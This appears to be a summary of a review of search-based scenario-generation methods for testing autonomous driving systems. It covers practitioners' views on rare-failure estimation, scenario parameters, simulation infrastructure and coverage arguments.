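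The practitioners already used techniques similar to one of the eight, which estimates the probability of rare failures. It works through a series of increasingly dangerous levels, generating new scenarios from those that reached the previous level. The practitioners also valued tests at the limit of what a vehicle can handle, because differences between systems are clearest there. The review does not measure how often the company uses search, and one company cannot represent the industry.

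Practitioners considered the number of parameters a major concern. They said that even simple scenarios need many, and that papers often don't make clear which ones the researchers vary or how they handle the size of the parameter space. They also doubted that some generated scenarios were realistic and preferred methods that learn from real traffic.

Other obstacles were more practical. A search over trajectories needs to modify scenarios and simulate them at scale, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that testers cannot fully modify, and its infrastructure does not yet support arbitrary simulation at scale. Methods with several stages are also hard to fit into existing tools, and practitioners wanted a common framework for comparing methods.

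Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how a system's architecture should affect testing, and how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. Song and colleagues found 16 relevant papers for the first question and only one for the second. That paper selects and varies real driving situations to cover more of the space of possible situations, but how much coverage is enough is still an open question.
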